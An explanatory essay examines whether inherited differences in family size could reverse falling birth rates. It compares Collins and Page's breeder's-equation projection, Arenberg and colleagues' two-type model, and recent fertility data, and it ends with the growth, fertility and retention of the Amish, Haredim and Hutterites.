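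Even so, Akbari and colleagues found 479 regions where they put the probability of selection above 99 percent. An immune gene variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 percent in 4,000 years. But such sustained selection accounts for only about 2 percent of all the changes in frequency. The rest came from drift and from selection that changed direction.

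At the median strength found for ancient selection, a variant at 50 percent frequency moves by about 0.1 percentage points per generation. A variant that adds 0.02 children per copy today would move by 0.2 points. Selection on the variants with the clearest links to family size is therefore not weak by historical standards, if the scans have not overestimated their effects. However, ancient selection had hundreds of generations to act.

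The long rise in the education score also appeared with weights from East Asian genome scans, whose ancestry errors should be unrelated to those in European scans. It appeared again with weights from family studies, but only weakly, with P values between 0.015 and 0.029. Selection probably acted on some trait that shares these variants, but nobody can say which trait that was in societies without schools.

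This evidence does not show what has happened since birth rates fell. Most of the rise in the education score happened more than 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then is close to zero. The main model assumes constant selection, and the researchers looked for changes in selection by comparing periods of 2,000 years. Iceland's fall of 0.08 standard deviations over 80 years is smaller than the 0.13 uncertainty in their estimate for the whole 10,000 years.

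Past selection is also a poor predictor of selection today. Gao notes that selection for the ability to digest milk as an adult was strong 100 to 150 generations ago and has been far weaker since. Conversely, the two regions most strongly associated with number of children today show no sign of sustained positive selection in the past. Their advantage could be new, as re-adaptation would require, or it could have appeared and disappeared many times. Ancient DNA cannot yet distinguish these possibilities, because the dates of skeletons can be off by 10 to 20 generations, and in most of Europe birth rates began to fall only about five generations ago.

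## A projection in which inherited fertility reverses the decline

Researchers can calculate what should happen to birth rates if family size is as heritable as twin studies suggest, although ancient DNA cannot yet show how people's genes have responded to the decline. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2019) projects the world's population using the United Nations' method, with one equation changed to account for heritable fertility. In this projection, birth rates in Europe and North America rise back above replacement before 2100.

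### Changing one equation

The UN method divides each country's history into three phases. Fertility is high in the first phase, which every country has now left, and falls below replacement in the second. In the third, it fluctuates around a long-term mean, μ:

next fertility − μ = ρ × (current fertility − μ) + random shock

Each step lasts five years, and ρ sets how slowly a country returns to its mean, μ. If μ is 1.8 and ρ is 0.9, a country with 1.4 children per woman rises to 1.44 after five years. It then keeps approaching 1.8 and passes it only by chance. At the time, the evidence for this third phase came from 54 five-year periods in 21 countries.

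Collins and Page kept the first two phases and replaced the third with the breeder's equation:

change in five years = (h² / g) × (average family size among children − current fertility) + random shock

The term in brackets is the selection differential, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation. The projection uses a g of six and a heritability of 0.3, the midpoint of the 0.2 to 0.4 range from twin and family studies. Each step therefore adds a twentieth of the selection differential to fertility.

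### Why the rise never slows

The selection differential depends on how family sizes vary. Collins and Page assumed that they follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at random at a constant average rate. With a mean of 1.6 children, 20 percent of women would have none, 32 percent one, 26 percent two, 14 percent three and 8 percent four or more. These proportions are close to those in the earlier example of ten women.

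If f is mean fertility, the share of women with i children is

f^i × e^(−f) / i!

A woman with i children is counted i times when the children report their family size. The share of children who come from families of i is therefore i/f times the share of women, which simplifies to

f^(i−1) × e^(−f) / (i−1)!

This is the same Poisson distribution, shifted by one. A child in a family of i children has i − 1 siblings, so the number of siblings per child has the same distribution as the number of children per woman. The average child therefore has f siblings and comes from a family of f + 1 children.

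The selection differential is therefore always exactly one child, and fertility rises by 0.05 every five years, or 0.3 per generation. Collins and Page describe fertility as tending toward the average child's family size, but that size is always one child above current fertility. A country that reached 2.46 in 2100 would reach about 4.5 by 2300. They do not expect growth to continue indefinitely and mention that cultural or political forces may restrain it, but the equation has no term for such restraint.

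### Do real families follow this pattern?

Family sizes would follow a Poisson distribution if all women had the same inclination to have children and differed only by luck, but then there would be no differences in inclination to inherit. Inherited differences widen the spread of family sizes, while couples who aim for two children and stop there narrow it. The Poisson distribution has the right spread only if these two effects cancel. In *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*, a review of the paper for the Institute for Family Studies, Robert VerBruggen regrets that it did not use actual family sizes, though he adds that other research found the Poisson pattern a good fit.

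Collins and Page cite a Danish figure that partly tests the model's assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution. Among people born in 1968 and 1969, 8.8 percent had four or more siblings. If their mothers' generation averaged 2.1 children, the Poisson distribution predicts 16 percent. A binomial distribution with a maximum of ten children, which Collins had used in an earlier paper, predicts 10 percent. The selection differential under the binomial distribution is 1 − f/10, or 0.79 children at a mean of 2.1. This suggests that fertility should rise about a fifth more slowly than the model projects.

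Collins and Page cite the same Danish group as evidence that having many children runs in families, because the 8.8 percent accounted for 15.1 percent of the group's births by the end of 1994. But everyone in the group was then about 25 or 26, so people from large families may have started having children earlier without ending up with that many more. The figure also cannot separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

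### The projection for 2100

The table gives the median projections. Fertility is for 2095–2100, and population is for 2100.

| | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population | 660 million | about 800 million |
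| North American population | 500 million | 650 million |

World fertility declines in both versions from 2.52 children per woman in 2010–15. Africa's population hardly differs between the versions, because most African countries are still in the second phase, which Collins and Page left unchanged. Most of the difference comes from countries where birth rates have already fallen. Europe's fertility rises in an almost straight line, gaining 0.05 children per woman in each of 17 steps. The total gain of 0.85 implies a starting level of about 1.6.

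Collins and Page estimate a less than 5 percent chance that the world's population will stabilise this century. They do not expect the extra births to solve population ageing. In Europe, the number of working-age people for each person over 65 falls from 3.5 to 2.0 in their projection and to 1.7 under the UN method. When children count as dependants too, the number of working-age people per dependant falls from 1.6 to 1.0 under both methods.

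### How much depends on heritability

The next table shows how long fertility would take to return to 2.1 children if only genes changed. It uses the model's selection differential of one child and generations of 30 years.

| Heritability | Starting from 1.6 | Starting from 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (twin studies) | 1.7 generations, 50 years | 2.3 generations, 70 years |
| 0.1 (unrelated British and Dutch women) | 5 generations, 150 years | 7 generations, 210 years |
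| 0.022 (pooled genome scan) | 23 generations, 680 years | 32 generations, 950 years |

At a heritability of 0.1, European fertility would reach only about 1.9 by the end of the century, slightly above the 1.83 projected with the UN method. The large recovery projected for Europe therefore depends on a heritability of 0.3.

That value is probably too high for a forecast over three generations, because twin estimates include genetic effects that matter only under one generation's conditions, and the Danish estimates varied widely within a few decades. Collins and Page acknowledge that heritability can change and that different genes may matter in different countries, but they hold heritability constant everywhere.

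### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea goes back to Fisher, who in 1930 imagined a population in which 3 percent of people inherited a tendency to have twice as many children as everyone else. Their numbers relative to the other 97 percent would double each generation, so the two groups would be nearly equal after five generations (3 × 32 = 96). Murphy and Wang (2002) simulated the population of England and Wales from 1850 to 2050. With even weak inheritance of family size, the population in 2050 was 2.5 times as large as without it. They suggested that inheritance was already keeping birth rates in rich countries from falling even lower.

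Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, went further by proposing that a recovery had begun. Fertility in developed countries had risen from 1.56 children per woman in 1995–2000 to 1.66 in 2005–10, and they expected it to keep rising past replacement level. They argued that contraception, higher incomes and women's employment had lowered fertility most among people with certain genes, and that people less affected would then become more common.

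In one of their models, such a shock cuts average fertility from 3.6 to 1.8, but a single gene protects some women from it. If 1 percent of women are protected at first, fertility takes 7 generations to pass replacement when one copy of the protective version is enough, and 19 when a woman needs two. If 40 percent are protected, it takes one generation in both cases. The speed therefore depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The model also relies on a single gene with a large effect, whereas genome scans have found thousands of tiny effects.

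Another of their models uses the breeder's equation with the binomial distribution. Starting from 1.8 children, a heritability of 0.2 at first adds 0.16 children per generation, enough to pass 2.1 in two generations. The rise slows as families grow, but it stops only at the maximum of ten children. They took this limit from the Hutterites, a religious community they treat as an example of unrestricted fertility.

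The rise that inspired the paper was about 0.1 children in ten years, roughly what a heritability of 0.3 would produce. But it had other possible explanations. Collins and Richards mention research suggesting that fertility recovers once countries become sufficiently developed. The total fertility rate also rises temporarily when women stop postponing births, even if they end up with no more children than before.

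Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, argued more broadly against assuming that the fall in birth rates is irreversible. Besides selection, they pointed to the difficulty of keeping everyone in a large, diverse population to the same small-family norm, and to the growing resources that modern life demands. Collins and Page added selection to the standard projection method so that they could compare its effect with the UN's figures.

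### What birth rates have done since

So far, birth rates have fallen instead of rising as the model projected. If fertility were rising in a straight line to the model's figures for 2100, it would have been about 1.7 children per woman in Europe and 1.9 in North America in the early 2020s. Pew Research Center, using UN data, gives current rates of 1.4 and 1.6. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that US fertility has reached a record low of 1.6.

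The original UN method also projected that fertility would recover in both regions, to about 1.8 by the end of the century, so part of the error comes from the projection that Collins and Page set out to correct. The UN has since lowered its projections, and its latest revision, from 2024, has fertility staying level in Northern America and rising only slightly in Europe by 2100. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. That is 700 million fewer than it projected a decade earlier and 2.2 billion fewer than Collins and Page's median projection. John Wilmoth, director of the UN's population division, put the chance of a peak this century at about 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier, according to IntelliNews' *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*.

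The decline is also nearly universal. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put world fertility at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judged that world fertility was probably already below replacement. They separated a worldwide trend from national ones in data for 236 countries since 1950. They report that 219 of the national trends are downward and none is levelling off, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

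They also found that most of the fall has taken place outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. If the same happens within rich countries, selection could slow. In Britain, most of the measured selection took place among people with low incomes and little schooling, so it would weaken if their families became as small as everyone else's.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that children come in whole numbers, so a generation's fertility can easily fall from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman if half of all women have one child fewer. At a heritability of 0.3, selection would take 50 years to make up the difference.

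### Does the miss refute the model?

Birth rates over a single decade are a poor test of the breeder's equation. Selection should have added only 0.1 children in ten years at a heritability of 0.3, and 0.03 at a heritability of 0.1. European fertility fell by about 0.2 from the level the model implies for 2010–15. If selection did add 0.1, changes in the environment must have lowered fertility by about 0.3. Such changes can easily be that large. According to Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, fertility in the mostly rich countries of the OECD fell from 3.29 in 1960 to 1.63 in 2019, almost three times as fast as selection raises it in the model at a heritability of 0.3.

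The miss does count against the model's assumption of a steady environment, and without that assumption the model is no longer a forecast. Collins and Page state the assumption openly, and write that new ways of life or technologies could delay the recovery. For example, robots and artificial intelligence could change who works, and virtual reality could become attractive enough to change how people spend time together. They also cite a simulation by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in which people inherit a preference for large or small families but copy their way of life from others. Fertility falls when a small-family lifestyle appears and later recovers as people who resist it become more common, but it can stay low if new lifestyles keep appearing quickly.

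Even so, Collins and Page had reason to expect smaller shocks in future. People in rich countries already had almost complete control over their fertility, child mortality was close to zero, and nearly as many women as men were in paid work, so any further fall in birth rates would need a new kind of cause. The argument was sensible in 2019, but birth rates have continued to fall, which suggests that some influences could still lower them.

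Collins and Richards had similarly taken fertility's earlier failure to recover as evidence that several shocks had delayed the recovery. That may be true, but this kind of explanation fits any trend in birth rates, because a rise can be attributed to selection and a fall to another shock that outweighed it. To test the genetic part separately, researchers would have to measure whether variants that increase family size are becoming more common at the predicted rate. The changes they have found in Iceland and Britain are far too small to add 0.3 children per generation, although the genetic scores used to measure them capture only part of the genetic influence on family size.

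In the Overcoming Bias blog post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson finds it suspicious that selection did not reverse the population declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or the fall in birth rates over the last few centuries, but is now expected to become strong enough to do so. The ancient cases are weak evidence, since nobody knows how heritable family size was then. The modern decline is harder for the model to explain, because family size was already highly heritable among Danish women born in the 1880s. One possible answer, from Murphy and Wang's simulation, is that birth rates would have fallen further without selection.

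In a comment on the post, a co-author of the 2019 paper conceded that whether fertility will rebound above replacement is a fair question. The co-author added that cultural explanations of a long decline must account for how culture can offset an effect that accumulates. If selection adds 0.3 children in every generation, a single cultural change that lowers fertility by the same amount delays the recovery by only one generation. To prevent the recovery, the pressure toward smaller families has to keep increasing. But the genetic gains accumulate only if the same variants keep their advantage, which the Danish twin results give reason to doubt.

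## A model in which inherited fertility does not prevent decline

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) show in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a population can keep shrinking even when family size runs in families and one group always has more than enough children to replace itself. Birth rates therefore need not recover in the way Collins and Page's projection assumes. Their reasoning was that women from large families tend to have large families themselves, and so should make up more and more of the population.

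### Two types of women

Arenberg and colleagues' model divides women into a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type, and ignores men. Each high-type woman has F daughters and each low-type woman has f. F is above the replacement level of one daughter per woman, and f is below it. A share p of high-type women's daughters keep their mother's type, as do a share q of low-type women's daughters. The rest switch to the other type. Arenberg and colleagues intend their argument to cover both genes and upbringing, although fixed shares do not fit standard models of genetic inheritance.

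Suppose first that nobody switches from low to high. Each high-type woman then leaves p × F high-type daughters, so the high type shrinks if

p × F < 1

With 1.2 daughters per woman, or about 2.5 children, at least 83 percent of high-type women's daughters must stay in the high type for it to maintain its numbers. If only 80 percent stay, 100 high-type women have 120 daughters, of whom 96 remain high-type. The other 24 join a group that cannot sustain itself, so the whole population eventually shrinks.

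Arenberg and colleagues also work through an example in which daughters of either type of woman can become the other type. High-type women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80 percent of whom are also high-type. Low-type women have an average of 0.33 daughters, 75 percent of whom are also low-type. The table shows the average number of daughters of each type that each type of woman contributes to the next generation. These four numbers form the model's transition matrix.

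| | Per high-type woman | Per low-type woman |
|---|---|---|
| High-type daughters | pF = 0.96 | (1 − q)f = 0.0825 |
| Low-type daughters | (1 − p)F = 0.24 | qf = 0.2475 |

After a few generations the proportions of the two types settle down, and the population then changes by the same factor, λ, every generation. This factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the larger solution of

λ² − (0.96 + 0.2475)λ + (0.96 × 0.2475 − 0.0825 × 0.24) = 0

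The solution is 0.987, so the population shrinks by 1.3 percent per generation, even though the high type persists and makes up three quarters of all women.

If the high type keeps 85 percent of its daughters instead of 80, the factor becomes 1.04 and the population grows. The change from decline to growth occurs at 81.3 percent. The example therefore proves that decline is possible, but a small change in one assumption reverses it. The decline is also very slow. At 1.3 percent per generation, the population would take about 1,600 years to halve.

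### Where the rise in birth rates stops

Selection still raises birth rates in this model. If the two types start equally common, women have 0.77 daughters on average, or 1.6 children. The average rises to 1.94 children in the next generation and 2.04 in the one after, then levels off at 2.07, just below replacement. At that point, the high type loses as much of its share through switching as it gains through larger families.

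In the two-type model, average fertility can never exceed 2.5 children, the high type's expected family size. Collins and Page's projection has no limit, because its selection differential stays at one child however high the average rises. Both assumptions are unrealistic over many generations, since some real groups have far more than 2.5 children per woman and no population can increase its family size forever. Whether birth rates recover to replacement therefore depends on how large families are in the most fertile groups and how many of their children also have large families.

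### Smaller families in high-fertility groups

Once the high type averages less than one daughter per woman, the population shrinks even if every daughter keeps her mother's type. Arenberg and colleagues present evidence that high-fertility groups are moving in this direction. They examined 48 mostly developing countries, which account for nearly 45 percent of the world's population and 60 percent of births. In 46 of them, women born more recently, up to the late 1980s, had fewer children by age 30 than women born in the 1950s. Later childbearing cannot fully explain this, because the number of children women had by older ages also fell.

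They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by whether they lived in the north or south, whether they lived in a town or the countryside, whether they were Muslim, and whether they had any education. Family size fell in every group, including those with the largest families.

Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed fertility fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019, a drop of about a quarter in roughly one generation, even though religious women had larger families.

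This is strong evidence against assuming that a group's fertility stays constant, but weaker evidence that every group will fall below replacement, because the averages of large groups can hide small communities with higher fertility. If the average among rural women in one Indian region falls from four children to three, some villages may still average six. A small community could eventually outnumber everyone else if its birth rate stayed high and most of its children remained in the community, though it would barely show up in national surveys at first.

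### Small families that spread by imitation

In the two-type model, a constant loss of daughters from the high type is enough to keep fertility low. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) found in *Correlations in fertility across generations* that low fertility lasts only if culture keeps changing. They distinguish the way of life people prefer from the one they lead. Children inherit a preference for a large or small family from their parents, but they can adopt the matching way of life only if they have seen it. According to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014), at least one of a person's randomly chosen role models must already live that way.

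*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes a simulation that starts with large families almost everywhere, although 80 percent of people prefer smaller ones. If everyone has ten role models and 1 percent of people have small families, a person who would prefer a small family has about a 10 percent chance of having a role model with one. If the preference remains at 80 percent, the share of people with small families rises from 1 percent to 8 percent in one generation, 44 percent in the next and 80 percent in the third. Birth rates can therefore fall far faster than genes or inherited preferences change.

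Once people can have the family size they prefer, selection starts to act on that preference. If people who prefer small families have half as many children as everyone else, their share of the population falls from 80 percent to 67, 50, 33 and then 20 percent over four generations. When Kolk and colleagues ran their model for 25 generations, fertility first fell, then recovered and kept rising.

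In Kolk and colleagues' second model, people can have several preferences, some of which differ from their parents', and new ways of life keep appearing. Selection may favour people who are not drawn to a career, but their children may be drawn to travel or online games. Fertility again falls and then rises, but not to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can last "only through continuous cultural change, introducing novel lifestyles associated with reduced childbearing".

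Such change may well continue, because ways of life can spread much faster than people can have children. A couple can pass their way of life on to two or three children, whereas a teacher may influence hundreds of pupils. Colleran describes a model in which a preference for small families spreads even against strong selection, provided that people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a large-family norm. Colleran also criticises most of these models for assuming, without explanation, that high-status people have few children.

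Imitation could also help birth rates recover. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) reviews studies which found that people's decisions about having children substantially affect the decisions of their relatives, colleagues and friends. As large families became more common, more people would have siblings and colleagues with several children, and some might follow their example.

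### How much inheritance has raised birth rates so far

Survey data can show how much the resemblance between mothers and daughters has actually raised birth rates. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used surveys of 966,498 women in 40 developing countries, who listed both their own children and their siblings. Vogl compared the women's average fertility with what it would have been if every set of siblings had counted equally, whatever its size. When the relationship between the two generations is a straight line, the difference is

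effect on average fertility = slope × (variance / mean)

The slope is the number of extra children a woman has for each additional child her mother had. The variance and mean are those of the mothers' family sizes, and dividing the variance by the mean gives the selection differential. The formula is therefore the breeder's equation with the slope in place of heritability. The slope includes everything that makes daughters resemble their mothers, from genes to religion.

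In populations with a total fertility rate below three, the effect raised fertility by 4 percent on average. At 2.5 children per woman, that is an extra 0.1 children, a third of the increase per generation in Collins and Page's model. World fertility fell by about one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, ten times the size of this effect.

Early in the fall in birth rates, the slope was weak and often negative. Where it was negative, women from large families had fewer children than women from small ones. Vogl attributes this to education. Better-off parents used to have more children than poorer parents, but as schooling spread, their children stayed in education longer and had smaller families. Suppose a prosperous family has eight children who go to school and later have three children each, while a poor family has five children who don't go to school and later have five each. The prosperous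 family contributes more people to the next generation, and because those people have fewer children, they lower that generation's average fertility.

The resemblance in family size between generations therefore cannot be treated as constant. In France, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that this resemblance halved between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s, after allowing for social and economic differences. Most studies of other rich countries have found that it stayed the same or increased.

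Mothers' and daughters' numbers of children can be weakly correlated even if most daughters of high-fertility mothers stay in the high type, because chance also affects how many children people have. Arenberg and colleagues infer from the weak correlation that high-fertility families probably keep few of their children in the high type. But in their own example, 80 percent of the high type's daughters stay in it. If family sizes in that example follow Poisson distributions with means of 2.5 children for the high type and 0.7 for the other, the correlation between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children is only about 0.05, half the correlation of 0.1 in UK Biobank.

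### Genes do not switch at a fixed rate

The most serious objection to the two-type model is that genetic inheritance does not work this way. Suppose women have large families only if they carry two copies of a particular version of a gene. Every daughter of such a woman inherits one copy from her mother but needs the second from her father. Her chance of being the high type therefore rises as the version becomes more common among fathers.

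The effect can be large. This example uses the same family sizes as before, 1.2 and 0.33 daughters, and assumes that the gene affects men's families in the same way and that half of all copies in the population are initially the high-fertility version. High-type mothers pass their type to 70 percent of their daughters in the first generation, 87 percent in the second and 96 percent in the third. Average fertility rises from 0.55 daughters per woman to 0.75, 0.99 and then 1.12, which is above replacement. A single gene with such a large effect is unrealistic, but genes with small effects also become more common as long as selection favours them.

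The two-type model also treats every daughter who switches as a complete loss to the high type. In the genetic example, a daughter with one copy has a small family but still carries the version, and her own daughters may have two copies. Switching is therefore a better description of leaving a religious community than of genetic inheritance.

David Lam raised this objection before the current debate, in reply to a 1993 study by the demographers Samuel Preston and Cameron Campbell. They had used fixed switching rates to examine how differences in fertility affect the distribution of IQ. Lam argued that their result, a population whose composition eventually stops changing, depended on keeping those rates fixed. Arenberg and colleagues answer that their argument requires only that the population's total size shrink, not that its composition stop changing. In the simple case without switching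 from low to high, it is enough for p × F to stay below one from some generation onwards, even if both numbers keep changing.

They also built three variants of the model. In one, the switching rates change over time. In another, they depend on how common each type is. The third adds men and couple formation. The population shrinks in all three, although high-type women always have more than one daughter and keep a larger share of their daughters than low-type women do. The variants prove that decline does not require fixed rates, but not that it is likely under ordinary genetic inheritance. If a gene version always gave its carriers more than enough children to replace themselves, it would eventually spread to nearly everyone, and the population would grow.

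The decline in family size among high-fertility groups is a better argument against a genetic recovery, because it does not depend on how children inherit their type. Dennig and Tarbush (2026), in *Economic dynamics with differential fertility*, analyse a general model in which parents pass on a characteristic that affects how many children they have. If everyone's number of children changes by the same proportion, the population's composition develops exactly as before, and only its growth rate changes. This holds even if the proportion varies between generations. In the two-type example with 85 percent retention, a 4 percent fall in everyone's family size is enough to turn growth into decline, even though the high type would still make up 81 percent of women.

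### What could keep offsetting selection

In the exchange on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a co-author of the 2019 projection asked how culture could keep offsetting an effect that accumulates. In Kolk and colleagues' second model, it does so because new ways of life keep lowering fertility as selection raises it. In the two-type model, the effect stops accumulating because some daughters of the high-fertility type keep switching to the low-fertility type. The first process could hold back both genetic and cultural recovery in fertility, while the second applies mainly to cultural recovery.

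The co-author called for more research on how cultural change and inheritance interact. Hanson accepts that selection might reverse the decline, but doubts that this would solve what he considers the deeper problem, which is that cultures drift toward norms that are bad for their survival. He expects that even if today's most fertile religious groups replaced everyone else, their descendants' culture would drift too, unless they found better ways to limit change.

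*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting (2026)* trained a neural network on countries' past birth rates without building in an assumption about how far fertility should recover. The network predicts that fertility will rise only modestly where it is lowest and keep falling in populations just above 1.5 children per woman, so that very low fertility becomes more widespread by 2038. Its central forecasts were more accurate than the UN's where fertility was already very low. But twelve years is less than half a generation, and even at a heritability of 0.3, selection would add only about 0.1 children per woman in that time, so we can infer little from the forecast about the longer run.

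Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group could still make the population grow if it had enough children and few enough of them left. If nobody joins from outside and families stay as large, the share of children the group has to keep to avoid shrinking is 2.1 divided by its number of children per woman. That share is 70 percent for a group with three children per woman, 53 percent with four and 35 percent with six.

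## The Amish, the Haredim and the Hutterites

The Amish of North America have about six children per woman, and at least 85 percent of those children stay in the community. About a third would be enough to maintain their numbers. The Haredim, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, have slightly larger families and keep a similar share of their children. The Hutterites, who live on communal farms in western Canada and the northern United States, had more than ten children per woman in the middle of the twentieth century, one of the highest birth rates ever recorded. These three groups should be the strongest candidates for reversing the fall in birth rates by outgrowing everyone else.

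| | Amish | Haredim in Israel | Hutterites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier population | 318,390 (2017) | 750,000 (2009) | 8,542 (1950) |
| Latest population | 421,200 (2026) | 1,452,350 (2025) | 58,392 (2024) |
| Children per woman | About 6, no clear trend | 6.5, down from 7.5 in 2003–05 | 4.8 in 1990, down from over 10 |
| Share of children who stay | 85% or more | About 87% | 98% into the 1970s, lower now |
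| Doubling time | 22 years | 17 years | 17 years in 1950, at least 48 now |

### The Amish

The Amish baptise adults rather than infants, so their children become members only if they join the church as young adults. Most speak Pennsylvania Dutch, a variety of German, and many groups restrict telephones. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), an annual estimate from Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, puts their number at 421,200, 32 percent more than in 2017. Few outsiders join, so nearly all the growth comes from large families and high retention.

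The Young Center says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At the average growth rate since 2017 it would double in 22 years, and at the past year's rate of 2.5 percent, in 28. The single-year figure deserves little weight because the centre pieces its estimates together from almanacs, newsletters and local informants, and the number of Amish congregations rose by 5.5 percent in the same twelve months. Over a longer period, Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) gives a growth rate that implies a doubling about every 21 years.

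It is harder to tell whether Amish families are getting smaller. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, used two independent sources, a large government survey that records the language people speak at home and 71 directories in which Amish communities list their own households. Both gave just over six children per woman, about the same as for Amish women born in the 1950s. The trend since 2000 depends on who counts as Amish. Among all speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, fertility rose in the late 2000s and then fell until 2020–21. But it was higher at the end of the period than at the start among people who speak German or a related language and have no telephone, who probably belong to stricter groups.

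Stone and colleagues also looked for birth control within marriage. Where couples do not limit their families, married women's birth rates fall with age only as fast as their fecundity does, so a steeper fall suggests that couples are stopping on purpose. Birth rates fall much faster than fecundity among American women in general and slightly faster among the Amish as a whole, but not in the survey's most traditional group, Pennsylvania Dutch speakers on farms without telephones. At that group's birth rates, a woman married throughout her reproductive years would have 11.2 children, compared with 7.1 in the directories and 4.1 for Americans generally. The 11.2 comes from a small sample, with only 244 women aged 20 to 24, but the contrast suggests that birth control is beginning to appear in the less strict groups.

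### The Haredim

Haredi life centres on religious study, which many men continue full time after marriage with help from the state. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, count 1,452,350 Haredim, or 14.3 percent of Israel's population. The Haredi population is growing at about 4.2 percent per year. Non-Haredi Jewish women in Israel have 2.2 children on average.

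Green (2024) reports in *Significant decline in the growth rate of the Haredi population* that Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, and has since fallen to 6.2. The official figure is 6.5. The 6.2 figure comes from administrative birth records, according to Ynet's *Israel’s high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn*. Ynet adds that the fall followed cuts to child allowances in the early 2000s but was smaller than expected, even though the share of Haredi women in work rose from 47 to 81 percent. All Israel News' *Despite world-leading fertility, Israel’s demographic forecast shifts as ultra-Orthodox birthrates decline* lists housing pressures, living costs, concern for women's well-being and more academic education for women as further reasons. Haredim are also marrying later. Israel National News reports that the married share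 of those aged 18 to 24 fell from 46 percent in 2014 to 36 percent.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* estimates that 13.3 percent of people aged 20 to 64 who grew up Haredi have left. The rate is 5.4 percent among Hasidim, who follow hereditary rabbis, and 8.6 percent among "Lithuanians", the other main group of European origin. It is 26.4 percent among Sephardim, whose families mostly came from the Middle East and North Africa. Many of those who left are children of people who had joined the Haredim, so families that have been Haredi for generations lose fewer members.

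The rate of leaving also depends on who counts as having left. About a fifth of the leavers call themselves "very religious", and many of these still send their children to Haredi schools. Without this fifth, the rate would be about 10.6 percent. That is closer to the figures in Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious*, an article on research by Out for Change, which supports people who leave. In that research, 12.5 percent of people born from 1997 to 2001 had left, compared with 8.9 percent of those born from 1982 to 1986 and around 7.5 percent in somewhat older groups, but about 13 percent of those born from 1957 to 1961 had left. Ynet's *Switching sides* reports a Pew Research Center survey which found that more than 90 percent stay, but the survey interviewed only 591 Israeli Jews, so it can have included only a few dozen people raised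 as Haredim.

Leaving has a large effect on the size of the Haredi population over time. The official projection for 2067 was 6.78 million Haredim, which the Israel Democracy Institute lowered to 5.86 million by accounting for people who join or leave. It expected 420,000 people to leave and 176,000 to join over fifty years, a net loss of 244,000, so most of the 925,000 reduction consists of leavers' descendants. The projection for other Jews rose by only 600,000, presumably because leavers have smaller families than they would have had as Haredim.

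### Comparing Haredi projections with the results

Short-range projections have done well. JNS's *The future of Israel’s haredi population* reports an Israel Democracy Institute forecast, made when fertility data ran to 2016, that Haredim would be 14 percent of Israel's population in 2024. Jewish Virtual Library's *Ultra-Orthodox Jewish Community in Israel* (2025) puts the actual figure at 13.9 percent. This was a fairly easy test, since most of the people concerned were already alive when the forecast was made. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* gives a share of only 12.5 percent, which, if correct, makes the forecast less accurate.

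Forecasts of the Haredi share later this century have fallen considerably. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics once projected that Haredim would be half of the country's Jews by 2059. The Jerusalem Post's *Haredi population projections to be less than previous estimates* describes a study by Alex Weinreb and Nachum Blass that used school enrolment and projected 35 percent. Recent growth supports the lower number. Between 2009 and 2025, the Haredi population grew by 4.1 percent per year and the rest of the non-Arab population by 1.4 percent. If both rates continued, Haredim would reach 35 percent in 2059.

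Projections of the Haredi share of Israel's population in 2065 still vary widely. In 2017, The Jerusalem Post's *Haredi population tops one million* put it at a third, whereas the revised forecast in All Israel News is 20 to 22 percent. The revision is based on a smaller Haredi population today, lower fertility and continued departures from the community. Projections for 2050 are much closer. The official figure is 24.4 percent, and the Israel Democracy Institute's *Haredim in Israel 2050* estimates about 22 percent.

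### The Hutterites

The Hutterites share the Amish belief in adult baptism but own their farms in common. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer's *The Social Biology of Very High Fertility Among the Hutterites* (1953) reports that their population grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, almost entirely through births. Demographers still use them as the standard for childbearing without birth control because, according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, Hutterite preachers personally checked the family records and the colonies followed the ban on contraception unusually strictly. Married women born up to the early 1900s had about ten children each.

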